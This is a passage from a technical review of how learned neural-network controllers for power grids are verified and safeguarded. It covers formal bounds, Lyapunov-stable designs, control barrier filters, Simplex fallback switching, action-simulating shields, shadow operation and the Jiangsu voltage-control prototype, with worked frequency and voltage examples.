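The true worst case lies between the tested and proved figures. The 53 per unit mostly reflects how loose the bounds still were when the search stopped, after 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the two larger ones, and is not a realistic voltage. The penalty reduced this bound by a factor of about 150, to 0.35. That is a real advance, but 0.35 is still far too much for operation, because the proof does not rule out a bus with a limit of 1.05 reaching 1.40.

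Another limitation of these proofs is that they bound the voltages that the network predicts, which are not quite the voltages that the grid would have. On the 793-bus grid, the demand implied by the predicted voltages at each bus matched the actual demand only to about 85 per cent for active power and 72 per cent for reactive power.

Giraud and colleagues also trained the type of network that most resembles a controller, which outputs only generator set-points. The proven bounds were much tighter for these networks, with generator voltage violations of at most 0.10 per unit on every grid and none on the 118-bus grid. But a separate power-flow program then has to calculate the line flows and the other voltages, and the verifier cannot analyze that step. The proofs therefore don't cover those quantities, which are most of what an operator worries about.

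Line switching is harder to verify than the choice of set-points because it changes the grid itself. Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, studied neural networks that decide which lines to turn off when wildfire risk is high. They searched for the loads and risk settings at which the neural network's decisions would force the operator to disconnect the most demand, even with the best possible generator adjustments. The search took 1 to 31 seconds on grids of 14 to 118 buses, with neural networks of up to almost 10 million parameters. On the 24-bus grid, it found cases 2.6 to 3.6 times as bad as the worst of 100 random samples.

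That method gives a lower bound, meaning the true worst case is at least as bad as the one it found. The result can justify rejecting a controller, but approving one requires an upper bound, which Chevalier and colleagues leave to future work.

Other studies each cover an important part of the problem. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) addressed line flows under the N-1 criterion, using the simplified power-flow equations. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) can include uncertainty in line properties as well as loads, but its power-flow demonstration uses a 24-bus grid. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025) applied the verifiers' methods to a grid with 8,316 buses. However, it bounded the solution of a conventional optimisation problem with simplified power flows, so it is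 evidence that the methods scale, but not that anyone can verify a controller for a grid of that size.

Verification tools are improving quickly. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the verifier α,β-CROWN settled 98.6 per cent of the cases in a power-flow benchmark, proving 62 and finding counterexamples in 6. In each case, the verifier had to determine whether a network's predictions stay within a chosen tolerance when the loads vary around one known operating point. This is much easier than determining whether they stay within tolerance over the whole range of loads in a year.

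Verifiers can also be wrong. On the competition's main set of benchmarks, 8 of the 13 tools gave incorrect answers or reported violations without a valid example. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such result. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote the program. In the longer term, the organisers want each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. A utility should want this too, because otherwise its safety case depends on tens of thousands of lines of code that it didn't write.

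### Controllers that are stable by design

Another approach is to restrict the controller so that training can only produce stable ones. The usual tool is a Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. This is an energy-like quantity $V$ that is zero at the desired operating point, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path that the system can take:

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ for } x \ne x^*, \qquad \frac{dV}{dt} < 0 \ \text{ for } x \ne x^*$$

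This is like a ball rolling in a bowl with friction. The ball keeps losing energy, so we know it must end up at the bottom without calculating its path.

Frequency control has a convenient Lyapunov function. Take one generator connected to a large grid, with $\omega$ the deviation of its frequency from normal and $\delta$ the deviation of its rotor angle from the angle at which it would settle. A battery beside it absorbs power $u(\omega)$ according to a learned rule. For small deviations,

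$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = \omega, \qquad M\frac{d\omega}{dt} = -D\,\omega - K\,\delta - u(\omega)$$

where $M$ represents inertia, $D$ natural damping and $K$ the stiffness of the connection, all positive. The energy is $V = \tfrac{1}{2}M\omega^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}K\delta^2$. Differentiating it and substituting the equations makes the $K$ terms cancel:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -D\,\omega^2 - \omega\,u(\omega)$$

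The energy therefore falls whenever $\omega$ is not zero, as long as $u(\omega)$ never has the opposite sign to $\omega$. In plain terms, the battery must absorb power when the frequency is high and supply it when the frequency is low. (At the instant when $\omega$ passes through zero the energy is momentarily constant, but the generator can't stay there unless it has already settled. A standard extension of Lyapunov's theorem covers this.)

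A network can satisfy the condition by construction. For positive $\omega$, the rule can be a sum of ReLU units,

$$u(\omega) = \sum_i k_i \max(0,\ \omega - b_i), \qquad 0 = b_1 < b_2 < \dots$$

with a mirror-image sum for negative $\omega$. The slope between two breakpoints is the sum of the weights $k_i$ up to that point. If the designer writes each slope as the square of a trainable number, no slope can be negative, so the curve passes through zero and never turns back. Training is then free to choose any shape from this family, and even a badly trained controller is stable.

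This also helps keep several controllers from disturbing one another. If each battery on a grid obeys the sign condition at its own location, each contributes a term to $dV/dt$ that is zero or negative, so the total energy still falls. Their owners don't need to coordinate or share their policies. However, the proof assumes that the batteries respond continuously and without delay. A controller that acts on an old measurement may push power in the wrong direction, and a full battery cannot absorb power even when its policy calls for it.

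*Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) extends the approach to small grids that can run on their own. Where no convenient energy function exists, developers can train a second neural network to act as one and use a verifier to check that it meets the Lyapunov condition. Two tools in the 2026 verification competition solved all 80 cases of this type, but those cases used a model of a small drone moving in two dimensions. For power grids, *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) checks its learned energy functions with samples, because the computation needed for formal verification rises steeply with the size of the system. Like ordinary testing, sampling can miss states where the condition fails.

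A stable grid can also exceed its limits. A Lyapunov function shows that the system eventually returns to its operating point, but not how far it strays on the way. Suppose a disturbance leaves the generator's frequency at exactly 50 Hz but moves its angle well away from where it will settle. If the stored energy is enough to shift the frequency by 1.2 Hz and there is little damping, the frequency can dip to nearly 48.8 Hz even as $V$ keeps falling. By then, automatic systems in continental Europe would already have begun disconnecting customers.

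A grid can settle smoothly at an unacceptable operating point, such as one with a line at 120 per cent of its thermal limit or a bus at 1.08 per unit. To guarantee that the grid stays within its limits, the engineer needs to find a region that lies entirely inside them and prove that the system never leaves it once inside. *Power System CBFs* (2026) finds that researchers have formalised this for frequency but that the work on voltage is less developed. It also reports that calculations enclosing every possible path are feasible for power-system models of moderate size.

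### Simulators and competitions

Grid2Op is the best-known platform for testing learned grid controllers in simulation. Researchers can compare their methods directly because they can use the same grids and scenarios.

The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions became harder over time. Van der Sar and colleagues describe a small trial in 2019, two contests in 2020 on feasibility and sustainable energy, a 2021 contest on running a network "with trust", and contests in 2022 and 2023 on carbon neutrality. In 2021, agents also had to alert the operator when they predicted they would fail, which is closer to what a control room needs than a high score alone.

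The competition entries often combine a learned policy with handwritten rules. Van der Sar and colleagues discuss several such rules, including ones that take no action until line loading passes a threshold, reconnect lines, or return the grid to its reference layout. A competition score therefore measures the policy and rules together. A utility that adopted the policy but used its own rules would have to test the new combination.

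Like the power-flow solver in the ISO New England tests, Grid2Op does not model the seconds after a switching action, because it advances in five-minute steps. An agent can keep the simulated grid running for a month even if its actions would cause a dangerous oscillation on a real one. Developers need a second simulator that models these dynamics, even if it is too slow for training.

### Hardware tests, shadow operation and limited authority

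A hardware-in-the-loop rig connects the actual control computer, and sometimes actual relays, to a simulated grid. A special-purpose computer calculates voltages and currents in real time, typically in steps of tens of microseconds, and sends them to the equipment as if they came from a substation. The equipment's commands then change the simulation. This exposes faults that have little to do with the policy, such as a late message, a value in the wrong units or a command that the controller and relay define differently. Because the grid is still simulated, the rig can't reveal errors in the grid model.

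The next stage is shadow operation, in which the controller receives live measurements and proposes actions but cannot carry them out. This tests it on real data, including missing and faulty measurements that its simulator may not have included. A controller that decides every five minutes makes 105,120 proposals a year.

Those proposals are weaker evidence than the same number of independent tests would be, because consecutive ones are nearly identical. If the grid is under severe stress for ten hours a year, only 120 of them concern the conditions that matter most. The grid also never responds to the controller. If the controller proposes opening a line at 10:00, the measurements at 10:05 come from a grid where the line is still closed, because the operator did something else. Even when shadow operation shows that individual proposals look sensible, it doesn't show what would happen if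 the controller carried out a series of them.

A utility can start by giving a controller little authority, which lets an engineer prove a limit on its effects without examining its neural network. Suppose the controller may move each of three generators' voltage set-points by at most 0.01 per unit from the operator's schedule. If each movement raises the voltage at a particular bus by at most 0.006 per unit, the three together can raise it by at most 0.018. As long as the operator keeps that voltage at or below 1.03, it will stay under 1.05 whatever the neural network does.

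The calculation depends on the figure of 0.006, which may change when a line goes out of service, so the utility would have to recalculate it for each outage. The utility could then widen the range, add generators or extend the controller to nights and weekends as it gains experience. Certification has to establish statistically how many hours without failure would justify each step.

### The Jiangsu deployment

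*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* also describes how the Jiangsu voltage-control prototype works. Its developers used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards some randomness during training. The policy had to keep voltages in range and reduce transmission losses without overloading any line. The developers trained the policy offline, then retrained it periodically on newer data.

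The policy produces a decision in under 20 milliseconds in each five-minute cycle. The developers report that well-trained agents corrected voltages and reduced losses on real snapshots of the grid. Each decision takes less than 1/15,000 of the cycle, so even a much slower policy would leave time to run a full power-flow calculation on the proposed action, simulate the most important outages and ask an operator.

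The published evidence doesn't show that the "deployed" policy controlled the grid. The results come from numerical studies, in which the software took real snapshots and calculated what each action would do, rather than from measurements taken after generators carried out the commands. In *Grid Mind*, Shi and Wang (2019) presented an earlier system from the same research group, tested on 14-bus and 200-bus models. Their design has a supervisor verify each suggested action before anyone implements it, and they expected the system to assist operators in the medium term and take over the core of grid operation only in the long term. The Jiangsu prototype was therefore most likely advisory, and the safest reading is that it ran in shadow operation on live data.

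That is still more than most learned controllers have achieved, because the policy had to handle a real network model and the control centre's own data. But each periodic retraining produces a new policy, and Shi and Wang warn that subtle differences in how developers set up an agent can lead to very different results. Months of good proposals from earlier versions would not show that the latest one is safe, so a utility would need to repeat at least the main tests before each update.

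### Should infrastructure require mathematical guarantees?

Dalrymple (2025) argues in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* that trials of this kind are not enough for critical infrastructure. He directs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. He points out that tests cover only a tiny fraction of possible situations and can't show how a system will behave in the rest. Fixing the failures they reveal may create others. For example, a rule that stops an AI from shutting down a power station during high demand could also block a shutdown that an equipment fault makes necessary.

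One proposal is for an AI to produce a proof with each controller, showing that quantities such as voltage stay within set bounds. A separate program would check the proof before anyone used the controller. This would also address errors in verifiers, since a small checker is much easier to trust than a large search program.

The main objection is that a proof covers only the grid model it assumes. In one of Dalrymple's own examples, a controller passes its tests and then fails when a transformer overheats in an unexpected heatwave just as clouds cut solar output. A proof would cover that event only if the model included transformer temperature and allowed for weather that extreme. Engineers who didn't think of the event when they wrote the tests may not think of it when they write the model either. The same applies to a breaker that operators wrongly believe is closed.

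Dalrymple accepts that a guarantee holds only where the grid matches the model, and he wants operators to check continuously after deployment that it still does. Monitoring is reasonable for assumptions about things someone can measure, such as total demand or the number of lines in service, but it works less well for an error that the measurements hide.

Simulated tests depend on a model of the grid just as proofs do, which weakens the objection that a proof holds only for its model. If both use the same model, the proof is strictly better because it covers every case in the range. In practice, they rarely do. Verification often requires simplified power flows, a single moment in time or a small grid, while a simulator can include relays, delays and the swings after a fault. A detailed simulation of 1,000 difficult cases may well find a problem that the simpler model used in a complete proof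 cannot represent.

Requiring complete proofs today would in effect ban neural networks from directly controlling large transmission grids, because the best bound on the 793-bus grid still allows a voltage error of 0.35 per unit. Some people would consider that the right outcome for now. A more practical rule would require proofs where they already work, such as for the sign condition on a battery's frequency response or the effect of a controller with narrow authority, and require detailed simulation and staged trials for everything else. Giraud and colleagues note that an operator can clamp a generator's set-point to its permitted range but can't clamp the voltage at a distant bus or the flow on a line, because these depend on the physics of the whole grid. Keeping them within limits requires checking how each action would affect the grid at that moment.

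## Filters and fallback controllers that check each action

A safety filter sits between the learned controller and the equipment. It uses the latest measurements to predict what the proposed action would do to the grid, then passes on that action, a corrected one, or a command from a simpler controller. Because the filter works only on the controller's output, the size of the neural network does not matter. Engineers have to trust the filter's model of the grid instead, and that model usually covers a few quantities over the next few seconds or minutes. Su and colleagues classify several kinds of filter as methods that can guarantee a hard limit, though the guarantee may fail where the model differs from the real grid.

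### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns a limit into a rule about how quickly the grid may approach it. The engineer defines a safety margin $h$ that is positive inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. At each step, the filter chooses the action nearest to the proposed one that satisfies

$$h_{next} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_{now}$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the margin that one step may use up. (Reinforcement learning uses the same symbol for its discount factor, but the two are unrelated.)

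On the 50 GW system with an inertia of 4 seconds, each gigawatt of shortfall lowers the frequency by 0.125 Hz per second. Suppose that the frequency is 49.70 Hz, the lower limit is 49.50 Hz, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the filter acts once a second. The margin is 0.20 Hz, so the frequency may fall by at most 0.10 Hz in the next second, and the shortfall may be at most 0.10/0.125 = 0.8 GW. If the learned controller proposes a battery output that would leave a shortfall of 1.2 GW, the filter adds 0.4 GW. If the controller keeps making the same proposal, and the governors do nothing, the corrections grow:

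| Time (s) | Frequency (Hz) | Margin (Hz) | Permitted fall (Hz) | Permitted shortfall (GW) | Correction (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 49.600 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 49.550 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 49.525 | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Without the filter, the frequency would fall below 49.50 Hz after 1.3 seconds. With it, the frequency approaches that limit but never crosses it. The filter's rule does not bring the frequency back to 50 Hz, so it stays half a hertz below normal unless the controller restores it.

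$\gamma$ sets how early the filter acts. With $\gamma$ = 1, the filter would let the first proposal through unchanged and then have to make up 0.8 GW a second later. With $\gamma$ = 0.1, it would permit a shortfall of only 0.16 GW and correct the first proposal by 1.04 GW, even though the frequency is still well inside the limit.

A real filter protects many limits and adjusts many devices at once, so at every step it finds the nearest permitted action by solving a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program. Standard solvers can be too slow for equipment that acts at very high rates, so Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) derive a direct formula to replace them in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*. Filters can also enforce limits on quantities other than frequency. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026)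 suggests placing a barrier filter over automatic generation control to protect transmission lines. In a simplified model of the network, the line flows vary linearly with the control commands, which makes the filter's condition easy to compute.

Voltage is harder to control because a command to a generator's voltage regulator passes through several stages before the voltage changes. *Power System CBFs* applies the barrier condition to the whole chain, which has four stages on one test system and five on the other. The filter can protect a limit only if the grid currently meets it. On the 39-bus test system, it supervised the voltage of only seven of the ten generators because some start outside the band of 0.95 to 1.05 per unit.

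### Barrier filters in simulation

Mohamed, Nguyen and Kundur (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning-based Automatic Generation Control*, put a barrier filter around a learned version of the central loop that corrects frequency. Their model has two areas joined by one line, each with a thermal and a hydro generator. Every two seconds the agent reads the frequencies and the flow on the line between the areas, and proposes new set-points for the generators. The filter predicts the frequencies half a second ahead. It keeps them within 0.4 Hz of normal, using the margin

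$$h = 0.4^2 - (\Delta f)^2$$

where $\Delta f$ is the predicted deviation, so that one formula covers both high and low frequency.

The researchers demonstrated the filter on its own by giving it a faulty command that would have pushed the frequency more than 0.5 Hz too high. The filter levelled the command off and kept the frequency inside the limit when demand changed by 2 per cent during the same run. They then trained the agent with a penalty of 200 points for triggering the filter and 100,000 for breaking the limit. Over about 1,000 episodes, the agent triggered the filter a few times early on and never broke the limit. After a 5 per cent change in demand, the trained agent disturbed the flow between the areas less than a conventional controller did, and the frequency settled with less oscillation.

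The result is encouraging, but the test was easy. Each training episode ended as soon as the filter raised an alarm, so training shows that the alarm came in time but doesn't show that the filter could keep the grid safe for hours with a bad controller. The filter also used the same kind of linear model as the simulated grid, and Mohamed and colleagues leave the non-linear behaviour of real grids to future work.

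Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, designed a filter that adds a power correction to an inverter's conventional frequency response. An inverter is the power electronics that connects a battery or solar farm to the grid. The ideal filter would need data from the whole network, so they derived an approximation that runs separately at each inverter and uses only the local frequency and its rate of change. They tested the filter on a more detailed model than the one they used to design it. No part of the system was learned, but the same filter could in principle correct a learned command.

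The test grid had 39 buses, five conventional generators and five sites with inverters, and the frequency at the inverters had to stay within 0.07 Hz of 60 Hz. With the filters off, a sudden 525 MW rise in demand, spread over three locations, pushed several of those frequencies below the lower limit. With the filters on, all of them stayed within the limits, both in the simple design model and in a detailed simulation of the machines, lines and inverter electronics. The filters also worked with seven inverter sites and only three generators.

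### Invariant sets

A grid can be within all its limits now and still be certain to violate one later. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) distinguishes the states that satisfy the limits now from those that will keep satisfying them under a given controller. The second group is smaller because equipment has limited power and takes time to respond.

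Suppose the batteries on the 50 GW system take one second to respond and the largest sudden shortfall is 1.2 GW. The frequency can fall by 0.15 Hz before they act, so with the batteries idle, the lowest frequency from which they can still protect the 49.50 Hz limit is 49.65 Hz. A frequency of 49.60 Hz is still above the limit, but a sudden 1.2 GW shortfall would take it below 49.50 Hz whatever the controller did.

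An invariant set is a set of states that a suitable controller can keep the grid in permanently. If the set lies entirely within the limits, a filter only has to make sure that each action leads to another state in the set. A *robust* invariant set does this for every disturbance up to a stated size. Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, built a filter on this idea for frequency control. They write the grid as a linear model in which the next state is $Ax + Bu + Ed$, where $x$ is the present state, $u$ the action and $d$ the disturbance. The safe actions are then

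$$\Omega(x) = \{u \in U : Ax + Bu + Ed \in S \ \text{ for every } d \in D\}$$

where $S$ is the invariant set, $U$ contains the actions that the equipment can carry out and $D$ the disturbances that the designer allows for. A conventional optimisation program finds $S$ before operation begins, together with a simple linear controller $Kx$ that keeps the grid inside it.

Most filters let the network propose anything and then correct the result. Tabas and Zhang instead convert every possible network output into a safe action. The network produces a vector $v$ whose components all lie between −1 and 1, and the filter computes

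$$u = Kx + \frac{\lVert v \rVert_\infty}{g(v)}\, v$$

Here $\lVert v \rVert_\infty$ is the size of the largest component of $v$. To get $g(v)$, the filter shifts the safe set so that the linear controller's action is at zero, then finds the factor by which the set must grow or shrink for its edge to pass through $v$. With a single battery, this is a change of scale. If the linear controller would supply 0.2 GW and the safe range is 0.1 to 0.6 GW, an output of 0 gives 0.2 GW, an output of 1 gives 0.6 GW and an output of −1 gives 0.1 GW. An output of 0.5 gives 0.4 GW, halfway between 0.2 and 0.6 GW.

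The filter applies a formula, which takes a short calculation at each step rather than an optimisation. Training can also include the formula, so the network learns what effect its outputs have after filtering. The network can still reach any action in the safe set, so the filter reduces performance only through the caution built into that set.

Tabas and Zhang tested the method on a nine-bus grid with three generators, three inverter-based resources and three varying loads. The controller acted every 0.05 seconds and had to keep generator angles within 0.1 radians of normal. The filtered policy stayed within this limit throughout training and cost less to run than the linear controller. A second policy, trained with a penalty for violations, broke the limit early in training and then learned to stay within it. In a later test with a sequence of disturbances, this second policy broke the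 limit again, but the filtered policy did not.

The guarantee depends on the set $D$. An engineer can enlarge $D$ to cover errors in the model as well as changes in demand, but then the invariant set shrinks. In the battery example, allowing for a shortfall of 2.4 GW instead of 1.2 GW raises the lowest safe frequency to 49.80 Hz, and allowing for 4 GW raises it to 50.00 Hz, leaving no room for normal variation. The matrices $A$ and $B$ also describe only one arrangement of lines, so a utility would have to recompute the invariant set whenever a major line went out of service. Tabas and Zhang leave changes in network topology to future work.

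### Switching to a fallback controller

A filter can also reject all of the learned controller's actions for a while. In the Simplex architecture, a decision module switches between a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe and a simpler one that engineers trust. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that researchers first proposed the architecture for testing and upgrading controllers on running safety-critical systems.

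Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, applied the Simplex architecture to a microgrid, a small local network that can run with or without the main grid. The learned controller was a neural network that regulated the voltage of a solar inverter. The fallback was a conventional droop controller, which adjusts its output in proportion to the deviation. The voltage had to stay within 3 per cent of 0.48 kV.

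The researchers first computed a barrier certificate, a function $h$ of the state that is positive only where the fallback controller can keep the voltage safe from then on. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the decision module receives the state $x$ and the network's proposed action $u$. It estimates what $h$ will be one step later and subtracts $\lambda$, the largest error the estimate could have. It switches to the fallback if

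$$\hat{h}(x,u) - \lambda(u) \le 0$$

It also switches if the next step could take the state outside the range in which the error bound holds. Control returns to the network once $h$ would take at least $m$ steps to reach zero at its present rate of change. This prevents the two controllers from alternating rapidly.

To test whether the rule was too cautious, the researchers replaced the network with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the module switched away from the dummy at an average of 0.4921 kV, just below the limit of 0.4944 kV. It switched after an average of 127.4 steps and prevented a violation that would have occurred after 130.2 steps, about nine milliseconds later.

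The trained network brought the voltage close to its target in 68 to 81 milliseconds, depending on the microgrid's layout, compared with 102 to 116 milliseconds for the droop controller. It never triggered a switch to the fallback controller in these runs. The researchers then searched 100,000 starting states for small input changes that would make the network act unsafely, and found 8, 6 and 5 in the three layouts. All of them led to violations when the network ran alone, but none did with the decision module in place. Control returned to the network after an average of 7 to 19 steps. Ordinary testing would probably have missed these inputs, but the module can prevent such violations even when nobody has identified the inputs in advance.

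The neural controller ran on a computer outside the power simulator, so network communication delayed its actions by one step. The decision module and the droop controller ran inside the simulator. This arrangement is sensible for a utility too, because a failed data link then affects performance but not the safety check.

The design needs a fallback that engineers have already shown to be safe. Automatic generation control and voltage regulation have one, because conventional controllers have done both jobs for decades. Mohamed and colleagues suggest returning to a validated controller when their barrier raises an alarm. Switching transmission lines has no comparable fallback, so a filter there can take no action, try another action or call an operator.

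### Simulating each action first

Opening a line changes the grid in one jump, so a rule about how fast a margin may shrink is less useful. The natural alternative is to simulate the action before carrying it out. Malik tested such a shield in Grid2Op. It takes the policy's proposed action, simulates the next step and rejects the action if any line would exceed 98 per cent of its thermal limit. It then does nothing instead. (The main text also describes a search for the nearest safe action, but the implementation notes give doing nothing as the replacement.)

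Malik compared policies with and without the shield. In a "two-layer" version, a policy chooses among preselected switching actions and a lower layer carries them out. The 118-bus tests again used policies trained only on the 14-bus grid.

| Test | Controller | Steps survived, of 200 | Peak line loading | Actions rejected per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses, normal | Policy alone | 164 | 92% | none |
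| 14 buses, normal | Policy with shield | 188 | 89% | not given |
| 14 buses, normal | Random safe actions | 102 | 96% | not given |
| 14 buses, line outage | Policy alone | 50 | 121% | none |
| 14 buses, line outage | Policy with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| 14 buses, line outage | Two-layer with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
| 118 buses | Policy alone | 200 | 88% | none |
| 118 buses | Shield only | 200 | 91% | 18.8 |
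| 118 buses | Two-layer, no shield | 200 | 98% | none |
| 118 buses | Two-layer with shield | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

The shield tripled the survival time after a line outage, but the average peak loading was still 114 per cent, above the lines' limits. The outage itself probably overloaded a line, and the shield's only fallback is to do nothing, which leaves the overload in place. A shield with this fallback can only prevent the policy from causing a new overload, so it does not make safety a "runtime invariant" (a condition that always holds), as Malik describes it.

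The two-layer controller did much better after outages, and the shield rejected hardly any of its actions, so most of its success must come from better proposals. The shield's contribution is unclear because the outage test did not include a two-layer controller without it. A variant with a stricter, barrier-style filter had no rejections and a peak of 83 per cent. A controller that chose safe actions at random lasted only 102 steps in normal conditions, fewer than the unshielded policy, so avoiding immediate overloads is evidently not enough to run a grid.

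The transfer results give little evidence that the shield helps. On one unfamiliar grid, the two-layer controller with the shield survived 190 steps, with a peak loading of 84 per cent. Every controller survived on the 118-bus grid, where the shield clearly helped only the two-layer policy, lowering its peak loading from 98 to 87 per cent. The lower figure was within one percentage point of the plain policy's peak.

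A five-minute step leaves plenty of time to simulate one action, but searching for a good replacement is harder. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, measured the time this search takes on a 36-substation grid with 66,978 possible actions. A controller that simulated every candidate took an average of 184 milliseconds per step. Their alternative uses a neural network to predict the overload after each action and narrows the choice to 512 actions, from which the policy picks one. It took 0.9 milliseconds and earned 94.6 per cent of the exhaustive controller's reward.

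Both times are far shorter than five minutes, but these simulations check only the loading right after the action, not the N-1 criterion. A shield that enforced that criterion for 100 candidate actions, with the 10,000 contingencies that a large operator checks, would need a million power-flow calculations. A learned predictor could help shorten the list of candidates, but because it is also a neural network, a utility should still run a conventional simulation of the chosen action.

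### Wrong models and bad measurements

All these filters act on a prediction, and an error in the prediction uses up part of the safety margin. In the frequency example, the filter permitted a shortfall of 0.8 GW because its model used an inertia of 4 seconds. If the true inertia is 2 seconds, the frequency falls by 0.20 Hz in the next second and exactly reaches the limit. If the true inertia is any lower, the filter permits a violation. This filter stays safe for the next step as long as the true inertia is at least $\gamma$ times the value in the model, so a smaller $\gamma$ also gives more protection against a wrong model.

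Damare and colleagues had a very accurate model, whose predicted voltages differed from those in their power simulator by at most 0.21 per cent, against a permitted range of 3 per cent. They leave noise and uncertainty in the grid's behaviour to future work, and they excluded runs in which the battery changed between charging and discharging. Similarly, the analysis in *Power System CBFs* holds only between switching events and does not cover equipment reaching a hard limit, which is common in a serious disturbance. More broadly, Jin (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid*, finds that scaling to large power systems, handling uncertainty and fitting into existing infrastructure remain open problems for safe reinforcement learning.

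Engineers can allow for a measurement error if they know its maximum size. If a frequency meter reads 0.05 Hz too high, a filter that holds the reading at 49.50 Hz lets the true frequency fall to 49.45 Hz. Setting the filter's limit at 49.55 Hz solves this. The rate of change is harder to measure. If noise changes the reading by 0.001 Hz between two samples taken 10 milliseconds apart, the frequency appears to be changing by 0.1 Hz per second, which on the 50 GW system corresponds to a shortfall of 0.8 GW. Smoothing the signal removes noise but delays the response, so *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* recommends designing the frequency estimator and the filter together.

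If the filter has the wrong position for a breaker, it simulates the wrong network, and a small safety margin can't make up for that error. The learned controller probably gets its data from the same energy management system, so the same error can lead the controller to propose a bad action and the filter to approve it. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables two safeguards. A filter with its own measurements would protect the grid better than a more sophisticated filter that shares the controller's data.

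### Delay and running out of safe actions

A correct action can arrive too late. If the filter's correction in the frequency example takes one second to reach the batteries, the shortfall stays at 1.2 GW during that second and the frequency drops from 49.70 to 49.55 Hz. The correction, which the filter calculated for 49.70 Hz, then reduces the shortfall to 0.8 GW, and the frequency falls to 49.45 Hz over the next second.

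Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese varied the response time of their inverter filters and found no violations up to about 0.012 seconds, but growing violations beyond that. Violations started at shorter response times and were more sensitive to delay in the detailed simulation than in the design model, so an engineer who relied on the design model would overestimate how slow the filter could safely be.

A filter's correction can also fail because the equipment doesn't have enough power to carry it out. When Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese capped the output of their inverters, the filters at two buses required more power than was available, and the frequency at one of those buses fell below the limit. On the 50 GW system, if the batteries can add only 0.3 GW to the learned controller's proposal, the shortfall stays at 0.9 GW and the frequency falls below 49.50 Hz within two seconds, even though the filter works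 correctly.

The optimisation problem then has no solution, and a filter without a plan for this case might send no command at all. *Power System CBFs* adds a slack variable $\xi$, the amount by which the filter may miss the barrier condition, and minimises

$$(u - u_{proposed})^2 + \kappa\,\xi^2$$

where $\kappa$ is a large penalty. The filter now always returns the best action available. The price is that it misses the condition slightly even when a full correction is possible. With the condition written in gigawatts and $\kappa$ = 99, it corrects the 1.2 GW proposal by 0.396 GW instead of 0.4.

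The paper also bounds the resulting violation. If the slack never exceeds $\bar{\xi}$ and the grid starts in a suitable state, the margin never falls below

$$-\frac{\bar{\xi}}{\gamma_1 \gamma_2 \cdots \gamma_r}$$

where $r$ is the number of stages between the command and the protected quantity, and each $\gamma_i$ is a gain that the engineer sets for one stage. For voltage, with $h = (v - 0.95)(1.05 - v)$, four gains of 2 and a maximum slack of 0.0016, the margin stays above −0.0001 and the voltage below about 1.051 per unit. The bound is useful only if someone can say in advance how large the slack may get. A utility could also treat a large slack as an alarm, since it shows that the filter can no longer guarantee the limit.

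### Excessive caution and dependence on the filter

Allowing for model errors, noise or delay makes the filter intervene earlier, and a very cautious filter may block an action that would have helped. Relieving an overload sometimes takes several switching steps. If the first step briefly pushes a line to 99 per cent loading, Malik's shield rejects it and the overload remains.

Frequent corrections can also change how the whole system behaves. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, point out that adding a barrier filter to a stable controller can produce endless oscillation, trajectories that grow without limit, or unwanted resting points. The frequency that settles near 49.50 Hz in the worked example is a simple case of the last problem. Engineers therefore have to analyse the controller and filter together, because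 a proof that the controller is stable on its own doesn't cover the combination.

A controller may also learn to rely on its filter. If the filter corrects every unsafe proposal during training, the controller never experiences the consequences. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that such a controller may perform badly without the filter. If the filter is left out of training, the controller may repeatedly attempt unsafe actions once the filter is added, and each override reduces performance, according to earlier studies described in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025). That paper proves that, under its assumptions, a controller trained and deployed with the same filter eventually performs as well as one trained to account for the safety limits.

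*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a compromise in which the filter runs during training and the agent loses reward whenever the filter has to correct it. Damare and colleagues similarly deducted 1,000 points for any action that would trigger the fallback. Such penalties encourage the agent to propose safe actions itself, leaving the filter to correct the few unsafe ones that remain. The number of corrections is also useful to track during operation. If a controller that needed one correction a week starts to need ten a day, either the grid or the controller's inputs have probably changed.

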